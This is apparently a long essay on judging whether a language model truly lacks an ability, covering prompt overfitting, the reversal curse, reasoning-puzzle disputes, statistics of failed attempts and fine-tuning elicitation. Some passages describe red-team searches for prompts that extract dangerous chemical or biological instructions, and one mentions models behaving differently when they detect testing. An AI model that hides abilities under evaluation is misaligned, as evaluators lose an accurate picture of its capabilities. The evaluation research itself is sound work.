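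Even small gains from better prompts can matter when comparing models. When *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) tuned the prompt separately for each model, the top-ranked model on GSM8K changed. There is also no reliable way to improve a prompt. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) examined about 20,000 records of prompts, questions and results, and found that the same kinds of edit were associated with better results on some types of task and worse on others.

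### Prompts that fit only the questions used to choose them

A search can also seem to succeed when it has found nothing. Suppose a model guesses on 24 yes-or-no questions, and a program tries 100 prompts that make no difference. There is a 68% chance that at least one prompt gets 18 or more right. If one does, the program will report a prompt with at least 75% accuracy, but that accuracy will fall to about 50% on new questions. This is overfitting, and it is why chosen prompts are tested on held-out instances.

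Real searches do better than this, but part of their gain also disappears on new questions. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 prompts that search programs had rewritten. The rewritten prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the questions used in the search and 5.2 points on new ones. The ten prompts for MMLU gained only 2.9 points on the search questions but kept 2.6 of them on new ones. For the other seven, the average gain fell from 15.0 points to 8.9. Twelve of the 17 prompts improved on the search questions, and nine of those also improved on new ones. The other three each answered one fewer new question correctly.

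In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the search used only 24 tasks to choose among prompts for a program that researches a topic and writes a report. The researchers then tested the best prompt on 500 tasks on different topics. The score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a solid gain but smaller than the results on the 24 tasks had suggested. The last two prompts the search produced were longer than the best one and did worse, so more searching had stopped helping.

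How many questions does it take to trust a prompt's score? If a tester fixes a list of $M$ prompts in advance, a standard bound guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that every prompt's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true accuracy, provided that the number of questions is at least

$$N=\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, testing one prompt takes 185 questions and testing 1,000 prompts takes 530. If a program invents new prompts as it goes, $M$ must count every prompt it might write. For all $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, $N$ is about 11,700. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves a looser bound of this kind, which would require about 195,000 questions, and shows that in the worst case the number of questions must grow roughly in proportion to prompt length. Real searches favour sensible prompts over gibberish, and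 *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses this kind of prior expectation to get useful guarantees from less data. But the simplest solution is to set aside 185 fresh questions and use them once, on the final prompt.

Fresh questions from the same source don't catch every kind of overfitting. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that grow longer as the search program adds narrow instructions to fix particular mistakes. Such a prompt can keep its score on held-out questions of the same kind and still do worse on harder versions or related tasks. A tester who sees the model fail on a harder version may mistake the failure for a limit of the model's ability, when the cause is a prompt tuned to the easier version.

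## Failures that lasted across many prompts

Some reported failures persisted when people changed the prompt. Persistence alone doesn't prove a limit, but a limit is more credible if somebody predicted the failure, if it gets worse as the task gets harder, and if a known mechanism explains it. The failure should also appear under quite different kinds of prompts, and remain when the model is allowed to answer in another format. Three well-known cases meet these standards to very different degrees.

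### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models often can't do this with facts they learned in training, because a model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A".

They had GPT-4 invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Since these people don't exist, the models couldn't have read about them elsewhere. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about them. For 30 of the people, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The data also gave facts about other people in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be turned round. The test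 used ten new phrasings for each direction, some of them questions and some unfinished sentences. The largest GPT-3 gave these results:

| Order in training | Same order in the test | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Bad prompt wording can't explain the zeros in the first row. The researchers used the same ten templates to ask for names in both groups of people, and with those templates the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training.

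A model might still associate the description with the right name, but too weakly to produce it. To check this, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, and in 11 of them the right name was slightly less likely. They also tried models of different sizes, another model family (Llama), different training settings, a data set of 40,000 documents, and training a soft prompt instead of the weights, but none of these helped. They acknowledged that some untried set-up might avoid the problem.

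The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. After three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed between 97% and 100% of the facts they had just read. The name and the description are then both in the text, and the model only has to find one next to the other. To answer from memory, it needs weights that lead from the description to the name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains why ordinary training doesn't produce them. A left-to-right model learns the probability of a text as a product,

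$$p(x)=\prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

in which each token depends only on the tokens before it. The sentence about Daphne Barrington therefore trains the model to predict the description from the name. No factor in the product is the probability of the name given the description, so nothing directly strengthens that link.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents and asked for the child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten tries. This is weaker evidence because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, they tested only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, and, as they noted, a slightly different prompt might do better.

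Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six chat models on the same kind of invented facts. When the name had come before the description in training and an open question asked for the name, the models scored under 4%. When the question was multiple choice, with four names to choose from, they scored 65 to 78%, where guessing would give 25%. So training on one order had taught them more than the open questions showed. But the options also make the task easier, because the model can start from each name and recall its description, which is the direction it learned.

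Results for the facts learned in the other order support this explanation. The models named the person 85 to 94% of the time when asked directly, but picked the same name from four options only 22 to 31% of the time. When Lin and colleagues had models first write down the fact they were relying on, the models usually started with a name. One model took a wrong name from the list and attached the composer's description to it.

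The reversal curse also does not affect every kind of language model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, and 0% for Llama. Left-to-right models can also partly overcome the curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues changed the training data of a small left-to-right model, which then got 50% of reversals right, compared with almost none when it trained only on the forward facts.

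Such remedies may not teach a model that "A is B" implies "B is A". Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide parts of a text and have the model restore them. These worked only if the model had to predict, during training, the exact name or description that answers the reversed question. The model also seemed to store the two directions as separate facts.

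*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. A correct answer from a current chatbot is hard to interpret, since the chatbot's training data may have contained the fact in both orders.

### Failures predicted from the training

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, began with a prediction. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same difficulty. It should also do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. By Bayes' rule,

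$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

When someone decodes a cipher, only one output fits the input, so it shouldn't matter how common that output is. But a model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several outputs remain possible, and the second factor favours the more common ones. GPT-4, for example, decoded the odd name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

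They tested the prediction about rare tasks with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 1 is the usual textbook example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The prompt told GPT-4 the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with each of the remaining shifts. A shift of 2 can't be inherently harder than both 1 and 3, so frequency explains the results much better than difficulty does. The fit isn't perfect, because 13 was the most common shift in the web text they searched, but GPT-4 did better with a shift of 1.

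The theory also implies that two equally common tasks should be about equally easy. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in web text as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. Ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order. A poor sorting prompt would probably have lowered all four scores.

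This kind of evidence answers an objection that philosophers raised to early tests of GPT-3. Critics asked the model trick questions and listed the ones it got wrong. Such a list doesn't show which failures were accidental, meaning that a better prompt or more training would remove them, and which were necessary. Telling them apart requires working out what a text predictor can learn. The right answers must follow some regularity in its training text, and a prompt must be able to pick out that regularity. For instance, a model trained in 2020 can't have learned who won at the 2022 Winter Olympics, and this is clear without testing any prompts.

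McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and wrote that these showed which tasks were harder, not which were impossible.

Within about a year, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. It scored 99.9% at forming a word from the second letters of other words, a task on which GPT-4 had scored only 3%. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reappeared on harder items, such as sorting words that all began with "i". So the prediction about which tasks are harder held up, but a claim that language models can't do second-letter acronyms would have been wrong.

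### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported a failure that seemed to get worse with difficulty in just the way a real limit should. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models (those trained, like o1, to write out long chains of thought) four puzzles that a tester can enlarge without changing the rules:

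- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides along a line.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
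- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved small puzzles but almost no large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, their performance began to collapse at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing, it mostly collapsed at three pairs, although the solution has only 11 moves. Near the collapse, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of room left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

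The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen later said it was meant as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Still, one of its objections was clearly right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing impossible puzzles. They later dropped those puzzles, but pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs.

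Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks take around 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models could write. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before the limit. He suggested that the models had chosen to stop early. This doesn't fit the errors very well, since stopping early to save space would have left the list incomplete or abbreviated, but with eight disks the models typically made a wrong move around move 40 of 255.

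Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than list the moves themselves. Nearly all the answers were right, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models evidently knew the method, but programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks, and writing one doesn't require tracking the disks. Since supplying the method hadn't helped, the difficulty was probably in carrying it out over many moves. *LEAD* (2026) tests this more directly by giving the model the strategy and having it write down the position after each move, so a tester can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position.

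In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, so no single answer was long. The model still ran into trouble at around eight disks. When two copies of it worked together, trouble started earlier, at four disks.

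In River Crossing, by contrast, when the researchers used only solvable puzzles, the model solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. The model also had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, the puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed, although the prompt was nearly the same. That failure therefore showed a limit of the earlier models rather than of reasoning models in general.

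### Why a small error rate can look like a collapse

A model's score can drop suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi wrong 1% of the time, and one mistake ruins the solution. It would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

This calculation treats the errors as independent, which Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found doesn't fit the data well. They assume instead that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long text until a wrong token wins. In a simple case of their formula, with two ways to go wrong, accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

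$$a = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $r$ is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Across eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, the general formula mostly fitted well, though it failed completely in one case. On this account, no threshold exists at which reasoning stops, and a prompt that lowers $r$ lets the model handle longer tasks. Raju and Netrapalli were able to construct prompts that did so.

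If accumulated errors are the problem, correcting them along the way should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system makes a separate call to the model for each move, discards answers with suspicious formatting, and samples more answers until one leads every other by $k$ votes. If the right move has probability $p$ and competes with one wrong move, it wins with probability

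$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p=0.99$ and $k=4$, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, so the system would finish the whole puzzle without a mistake about 99% of the time. The real system made no mistakes, and relatively small models without long chains of thought were good enough. This shows that the collapse at eight disks was a limit on one model working without error correction. However, people had divided the task into steps, so the result doesn't show that a model could do that itself.

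### What makes a limit credible

A prediction made beforehand is weak evidence if it is only a confident guess. Taelin predicted that GPTs would never solve his A::B puzzle, and he soon had to pay out the prize. McCoy and colleagues derived their prediction from how the models were trained, and they also predicted which similar tasks the models should do well on. By contrast, two of the reversal curse researchers discovered the effect by accident while working on an earlier paper. The explanation came later, but it implies that models trained in a different way should avoid the problem, and GLM largely did.

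A score that falls as the task gets harder doesn't necessarily show a limit in the model's reasoning. In the Apple puzzles, larger puzzles also needed longer answers, and River Crossing eventually became impossible to solve. Either could lower the scores of a model that reasons perfectly. In tests of the reversal curse, accuracy is near zero for every model size rather than falling gradually. This is convincing evidence of a limit because the same templates worked for facts learned in the other order, which shows that the models understood the question.

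When testers try many prompts, how much the prompts differ matters more than how many there are. Slatton's careful instructions for playing chess all described the game in a conversation, but a bare game record worked for the next model. Ten paraphrases of a question similarly count as little more than one prompt. The multiple-choice questions were a more serious test of the reversal curse, and they did change the result.

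A new answer format may remove an obstacle or part of the task. A question with four answer options includes the name that the model was supposed to recall, and a model asked for a program doesn't have to carry out the moves. Success in these formats narrows the original claims without refuting them. The reversal curse still shows a difficulty in recalling a name or description that isn't in the prompt, and the Apple result still shows a difficulty in carrying out many steps without a mistake.

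I think the mechanism behind a failure is the most valuable evidence, because it shows which models a limit applies to. Theorems on what prompts can reach seldom show whether a limit applies to a particular trained model. The explanation of the reversal curse does identify the affected models, at least roughly. It covers left-to-right models that have seen a fact in only one order, but not models trained to predict in both directions. Accumulated error doesn't imply a common limit, because the noise rate differs between models and prompts. The results for newer models fit this. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level, and no model solved the fifth. Someone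 who had tested only one of the weaker models could have reported a limit at level four that held for that model but not for every model.

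## What a number of failed attempts shows

A tester with two hundred failures has more evidence than one with ten, and can use statistics to calculate how much more. The result depends on whether an attempt means another answer to the same prompt, another prompt, or another search by different people.

### No successes in n attempts

Suppose a tester samples $n$ answers to one prompt and all of them are wrong. If the model gets each answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The standard method rules out every $p$ that would have made the run of failures too unlikely, meaning less likely than some small number $\alpha$. The values that remain satisfy

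$$(1-p)^n \ge \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \le 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large $n$ the bound is roughly $3/n$.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

"95% confidence" means that testers who follow this rule will wrongly rule out the true rate at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely it was, before testing, that the model had the ability.

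Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, used the bound while training models to say "I don't know". They sampled 16 answers to each question and rewarded the model for that response if all 16 were wrong. At 90% confidence, 16 failures give $1-0.1^{1/16}=0.134$, so the model might still answer correctly up to 13.4% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore say that such a run doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) uses the bound to calculate how many failures are needed for a chosen limit. To get below 1% at 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 failures in a row.

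The attempts also have to be independent. At a temperature of zero, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so 300 runs of one prompt count as one attempt.

A rate that looks like zero may be slightly higher. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, asked a small Llama model for the best ways to rob a bank. In one setting, none of the sampled answers was harmful, but the sample was so small that the harmful rate could have been as high as 10%. They then calculated a lower limit on the rate without sampling. Their program explored the continuations that seemed most likely to turn harmful and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones it found. The total was about 1 in 750,000, and the true rate can't be lower than that.

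Hardly anyone would say that a model can do a task if it succeeds once in 750,000 tries. A claim that a model can't do a task is therefore useful only if it means that the model's success rate is below a stated threshold.

### Testing whether a rate is below a threshold

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester chooses a threshold, assumes that the model's success rate is at least that high, and rejects this assumption only if it makes the results too improbable. To conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, the tester needs no successes in 299 attempts, or at most one in 473.

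Fifty attempts cannot show that a success rate is below a 1% threshold, since even 50 failures are compatible with a rate of 5.8%. A test large enough to support that claim can still have low power, meaning a low chance of confirming an absence that is real. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, well below the threshold. A test of 299 attempts that allows no successes will confirm this only 74% of the time, because a single success is enough to fail it. With 473 attempts and one success allowed, the figure is 92%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations that reported missing capabilities were underpowered for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

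Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapted the sequential probability ratio test, which lets a tester stop early. After each attempt, the tester calculates how probable the results so far would be if the true success rate were low, say 0.1%, and divides that by how probable they would be at the threshold rate of 1%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the capability absent and a 20% risk of missing a real absence, testing can stop once the ratio reaches 16. With no successes, this takes 307 attempts, compared with 473 for the fixed test. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability really is absent.

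The tester has to choose the stopping rule before testing begins. Someone who keeps checking the ordinary bound and stops as soon as it looks good will declare too many capabilities absent. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a rule that ends testing once the estimates are precise enough and accounts for questions that belong to the same task.

Testing many capabilities creates a similar problem. If a model's rate is exactly at the threshold for each of 20 capabilities, separate tests at 95% confidence have a 64% chance of wrongly declaring at least one of them absent. The Bonferroni correction, one of those that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider, divides $\alpha$ by the number of capabilities. With 20 capabilities and a threshold of 1%, declaring any one of them absent then requires 597 straight failures instead of 299.

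Gwern's remark that sampling can't prove absence is about whether any working prompt exists. When the claim is about a rate, failures can be strong evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two rates of harmful output, 1% and 0.5%. Finding no harmful output in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Kaur presents this as stronger evidence than a single harmful output would be. That is true but slightly misleading, because one harmful output in 520 prompts would also favour the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, since a tester should expect two or three even at 0.5%. For rarer harms, finding none in 520 prompts is weak evidence, favouring a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

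*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper limits on capabilities. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test doesn't contradict this, because it sets an upper limit only on a model's success rate under one way of testing, and a different set of prompts could give a different rate.

### Many answers, few prompts

Suppose a tester writes 50 prompts, samples 20 answers to each, and gets 1,000 wrong answers. With $n=1{,}000$, the bound would put the success rate below 0.3%. But answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the 1,000 answers aren't independent attempts. Suppose 5% of the prompts this tester could write always work and the rest never do. The average success rate would then be 5%, but there would be an 8% chance that none of the 50 prompts worked.

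For a claim about prompts, $n$ is 50, and the bound is $1-0.05^{1/50}=5.8\%$. At most about 5.8% of prompts of this kind work, provided that 20 answers are enough to recognize one that does. Let $s$ be the success rate of a working prompt, $N$ the number of prompts and $m$ the number of answers to each. The share of prompts that work, $w$, then satisfies

$$w \le \frac{1-\alpha^{1/N}}{1-(1-s)^m}$$

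If a working prompt succeeds 90% of the time, 20 answers are practically certain to include at least one success, so the bound stays at 5.8%. If prompts that succeed only 5% of the time also count as working, the bound rises to 9.1%, because such a prompt fails 20 times in a row about 36% of the time.

Sampling more answers to the same 50 prompts can never bring the bound below 5.8%, but writing more prompts can. With 1,000 prompts and one answer to each, the same total of 1,000 failures would show that fewer than 0.4% of such prompts work 90% of the time. When prompts are easy to write, it is usually better to try more of them and sample few answers to each.

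Even if at most 5.8% of prompts work, someone who keeps trying could still find one. If 5% work, a person who tries 100 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one that does.

The calculation treats the 50 prompts as independent draws, but prompts from one team usually resemble each other. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped test prompts by similarity of meaning and assumed that all prompts in a group had the same success rate. On four sets of prompts designed to make models misbehave, counting every prompt separately overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. A similar correction would reduce the tester's 50 prompts to between 9 and 38 independent ones and raise the bound from 5.8% to between 8% and 28%. Kaur warns that using a reduced count in the formula this way is only a rough approximation.

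Prompts with similar meanings don't always succeed or fail together. Sclar and colleagues' two layouts differed only in their colons but scored very differently. Prompts with little wording in common can also share a flaw, such as describing a chess game instead of just listing the moves.

Nothing follows about kinds of prompt that the tester would never write. Kaur gives a simple proof. Suppose the model succeeds only on a type of prompt that is very rare among the tester's prompts but common among users'. The tester will probably see no successes, however many prompts they write, while users see them constantly. Two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, show how narrow a test set can be. Kaur found that their prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 messages from real users. (Most of those users weren't trying to cause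 harm, so this doesn't show how closely the collections match what attackers write.)

If testers draw prompts at random from real use, they can at least put an upper bound on how common any untried kind of prompt is. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives such bounds for categories that haven't yet appeared in a sample. These bounds would be of little use for judging a prompting trick invented later.

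### Looking for the best prompt

All these bounds are on the share of prompts that work, but one good prompt is enough to show that a model can do a task. Two methods are meant for learning about the best prompts from limited testing.

One is PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed to estimate the scores of many prompt templates cheaply. Running 100 templates on the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU would take 1.4 million answers. PromptEval runs a small share of these and predicts the rest with a formula from educational testing,

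$$P(\text{template } i \text{ gets question } j \text{ right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how good the template is and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. A template that happened to get mostly hard questions then doesn't look worse than it is. PromptEval can also use features of a template, such as whether it contains colons, to predict its score from those of similar templates. With about as many answers as it takes to run two templates on the whole test, it accurately estimated how scores were distributed over all 100.

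Maia Polo and colleagues suggest treating the 95% quantile, the score that only about five templates in 100 beat, as what an expert prompt writer could achieve. This seems to underestimate experts. For MMLU, they generated the templates with a method based on Sclar and colleagues' layout grammar, but an expert might add worked examples or change the whole approach. Their method, PromptEval, estimates results only for a given pool of templates, and they leave open how to choose that pool. They also found that the extremes of the score distribution usually took more data to estimate than the middle.

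The formula implies that a template that is better on one question is better on all of them, so it can't represent a prompt that helps only with, say, questions about dates. It is also useless when every answer is wrong, because it then fits best with a score of zero for every template, including the ones nobody has run.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for cases in which every prompt has failed so far. Even when a prompt never produces the behaviour in a test, it has some probability of doing so, and these probabilities can show how close the best prompts are to succeeding. Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If $Q(n)$ is the success probability that the best of $n$ prompts typically reaches, their forecast has the form

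$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive numbers fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts typically succeeds once in a million tries and the best of 1,000 succeeds once in a thousand. The exponent has halved, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, and the formula says that it will halve again with each tenfold increase. The best of 10,000 prompts should reach $10^{-1.5}$, or about 3%, and the best of 100,000 should reach $10^{-0.75}$, or about 18%.

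Jones and colleagues tested this by having a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. They chose one harmful sentence in advance and calculated its probability from the probabilities of its tokens, which let them measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of their forecasts for the single most effective prompt were that close, and 34% were too low.

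Checking for one fixed sentence is a poor test of most abilities. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted how many contained a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time. Sampling takes a lot of compute, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by drawing answers from a source that produces the rare behaviour more often, then weighting them to correct for this. On a set of harmful requests, 1,000 of these weighted samples gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones.

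The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that nobody adapts their prompts to what the model does, but people looking for a hidden ability do adapt them. The models in the misuse tests had mostly been trained to withhold the information, so the results may not apply to tasks a model has never learned.

This method also cannot show that no working prompt exists. As $n$ grows, the right side of the formula shrinks towards zero, so $Q(n)$ always approaches 1. The formula therefore assumes that some prompt will eventually work nearly every time, whatever the data. At most, it can show that finding such a prompt would take an impractical number of tries.

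### How likely the search was to succeed

A failed search is strong evidence of inability only if the search would probably have found the ability. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has the ability, and $d$ the chance that the search finds it if it is there. Assume for now that the search never reports an ability that is absent. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{able}\mid\text{search failed})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}$$

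If a model is initially 50% likely to have an ability, and a search that would find that ability 80% of the time fails, the probability falls to 17%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the probability falls to 47%, so the tester has learned almost nothing.

| Chance of finding the ability | Probability after failure, from 20% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 89% |
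| 50% | 11% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% | 64% |

The number of prompts matters only through its effect on $d$, which may be lower for five hundred paraphrases than for twenty quite different prompts. Two people who agree about the quality of a search can still disagree about what its result shows, because one of them thought the ability much more likely from the start.

Real searches sometimes report abilities that the model lacks, for instance when a prompt gives away the answer or the grading is too lenient. These false positives make failures less informative, as well as successes. If a search reports success 80% of the time when the ability is present and 50% of the time when it is absent, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to only 29%. Kaur makes the same point about attack success rates, which don't show how useful a test is unless we also know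 how often the test succeeds against a safe model.

Repeating a search helps if the repetitions are independent. If two independent searches each had an 80% chance of finding an ability the model has, and both failed, the probability that the model has the ability would fall from 50% to 4%. According to Kaur, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, basing each on the result of the last, has made only one attempt. A new attempt means starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. Even that may not be enough, because a detection rate of 80% could mean either that every search has an 80% chance of finding any given ability, or that the method always finds 80% of abilities and never finds the rest. In the latter case, the probability stays at 17% after the first failed search, however often people repeat it.

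Kaur recommends estimating $d$ with a positive control, a model known to have the ability. The tester runs the same search on it and records how often the search succeeds. Kaur says that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. Some researchers make positive controls by training models to hide a known ability.

Estimating $d$ well takes a fair number of trials. If a search finds the ability in eight of ten control models, the 95% confidence interval for $d$ runs from 44% to 97%. If the probability that a model has the ability was 50% before the search, a failed search would lower it to between about 2% and 36%.

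Another way to estimate a detection rate is to compare two teams. If one team finds 20 abilities in a model and another, working separately, finds 16 of the same 20, the second team's detection rate for such abilities is about 80%. This estimate is probably too high for hidden abilities, since the ones the first team found are likely to be easier to find. The record of past claims is an even less reliable guide, because people write about claims of inability that a new prompt overturned and seldom about those that nobody overturned.

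The detection rate also varies with the strength of the ability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) therefore treats a test's sensitivity as a function of how dangerous the system is. A search that reliably finds the ability in a control model with a 90% success rate may miss it in one with a 20% success rate. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If the model under test does this and the control model doesn't, the measured detection rate will be too high, and the failed search will be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

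## Training the model as a stronger test than prompting

If every prompt fails, a tester can fine-tune the model on examples of the task. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses, so if the model still fails, that is stronger evidence of a limit than a failed prompt search. A success is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model a new ability.

### Why training finds more

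A prompt search has to find words that bring out the ability. In fine-tuning, the tester supplies a question with a good answer, and the training program calculates how to change each weight to make that answer more likely. This works even when the answer is so improbable that it would never appear in a sample. If the model can already solve such problems, a small change to the weights may be enough to bring out that ability, and the change also affects its answers to other questions.

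Bayes' rule shows what the tester gains and loses. Suppose a model is 50% likely to have an ability. A prompt search would find the ability half of the time if it is there, and would wrongly report it 5% of the time if it isn't. Fine-tuning would find it 95% of the time, but would also succeed with 40% of the models that lack it, by teaching them. These invented rates give the following probabilities that the model had the ability before the test:

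| Test | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | 34% | 91% |
| Fine-tuning | 8% | 70% |

How much the false successes matter depends on what users can do with the model. If anyone can download and fine-tune it, an ability that takes an afternoon to teach is nearly as important as one the model already has. If users can only send prompts, the tester needs to know whether the model already had the ability or learned it during the test's training.

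### Revealing an ability or teaching it

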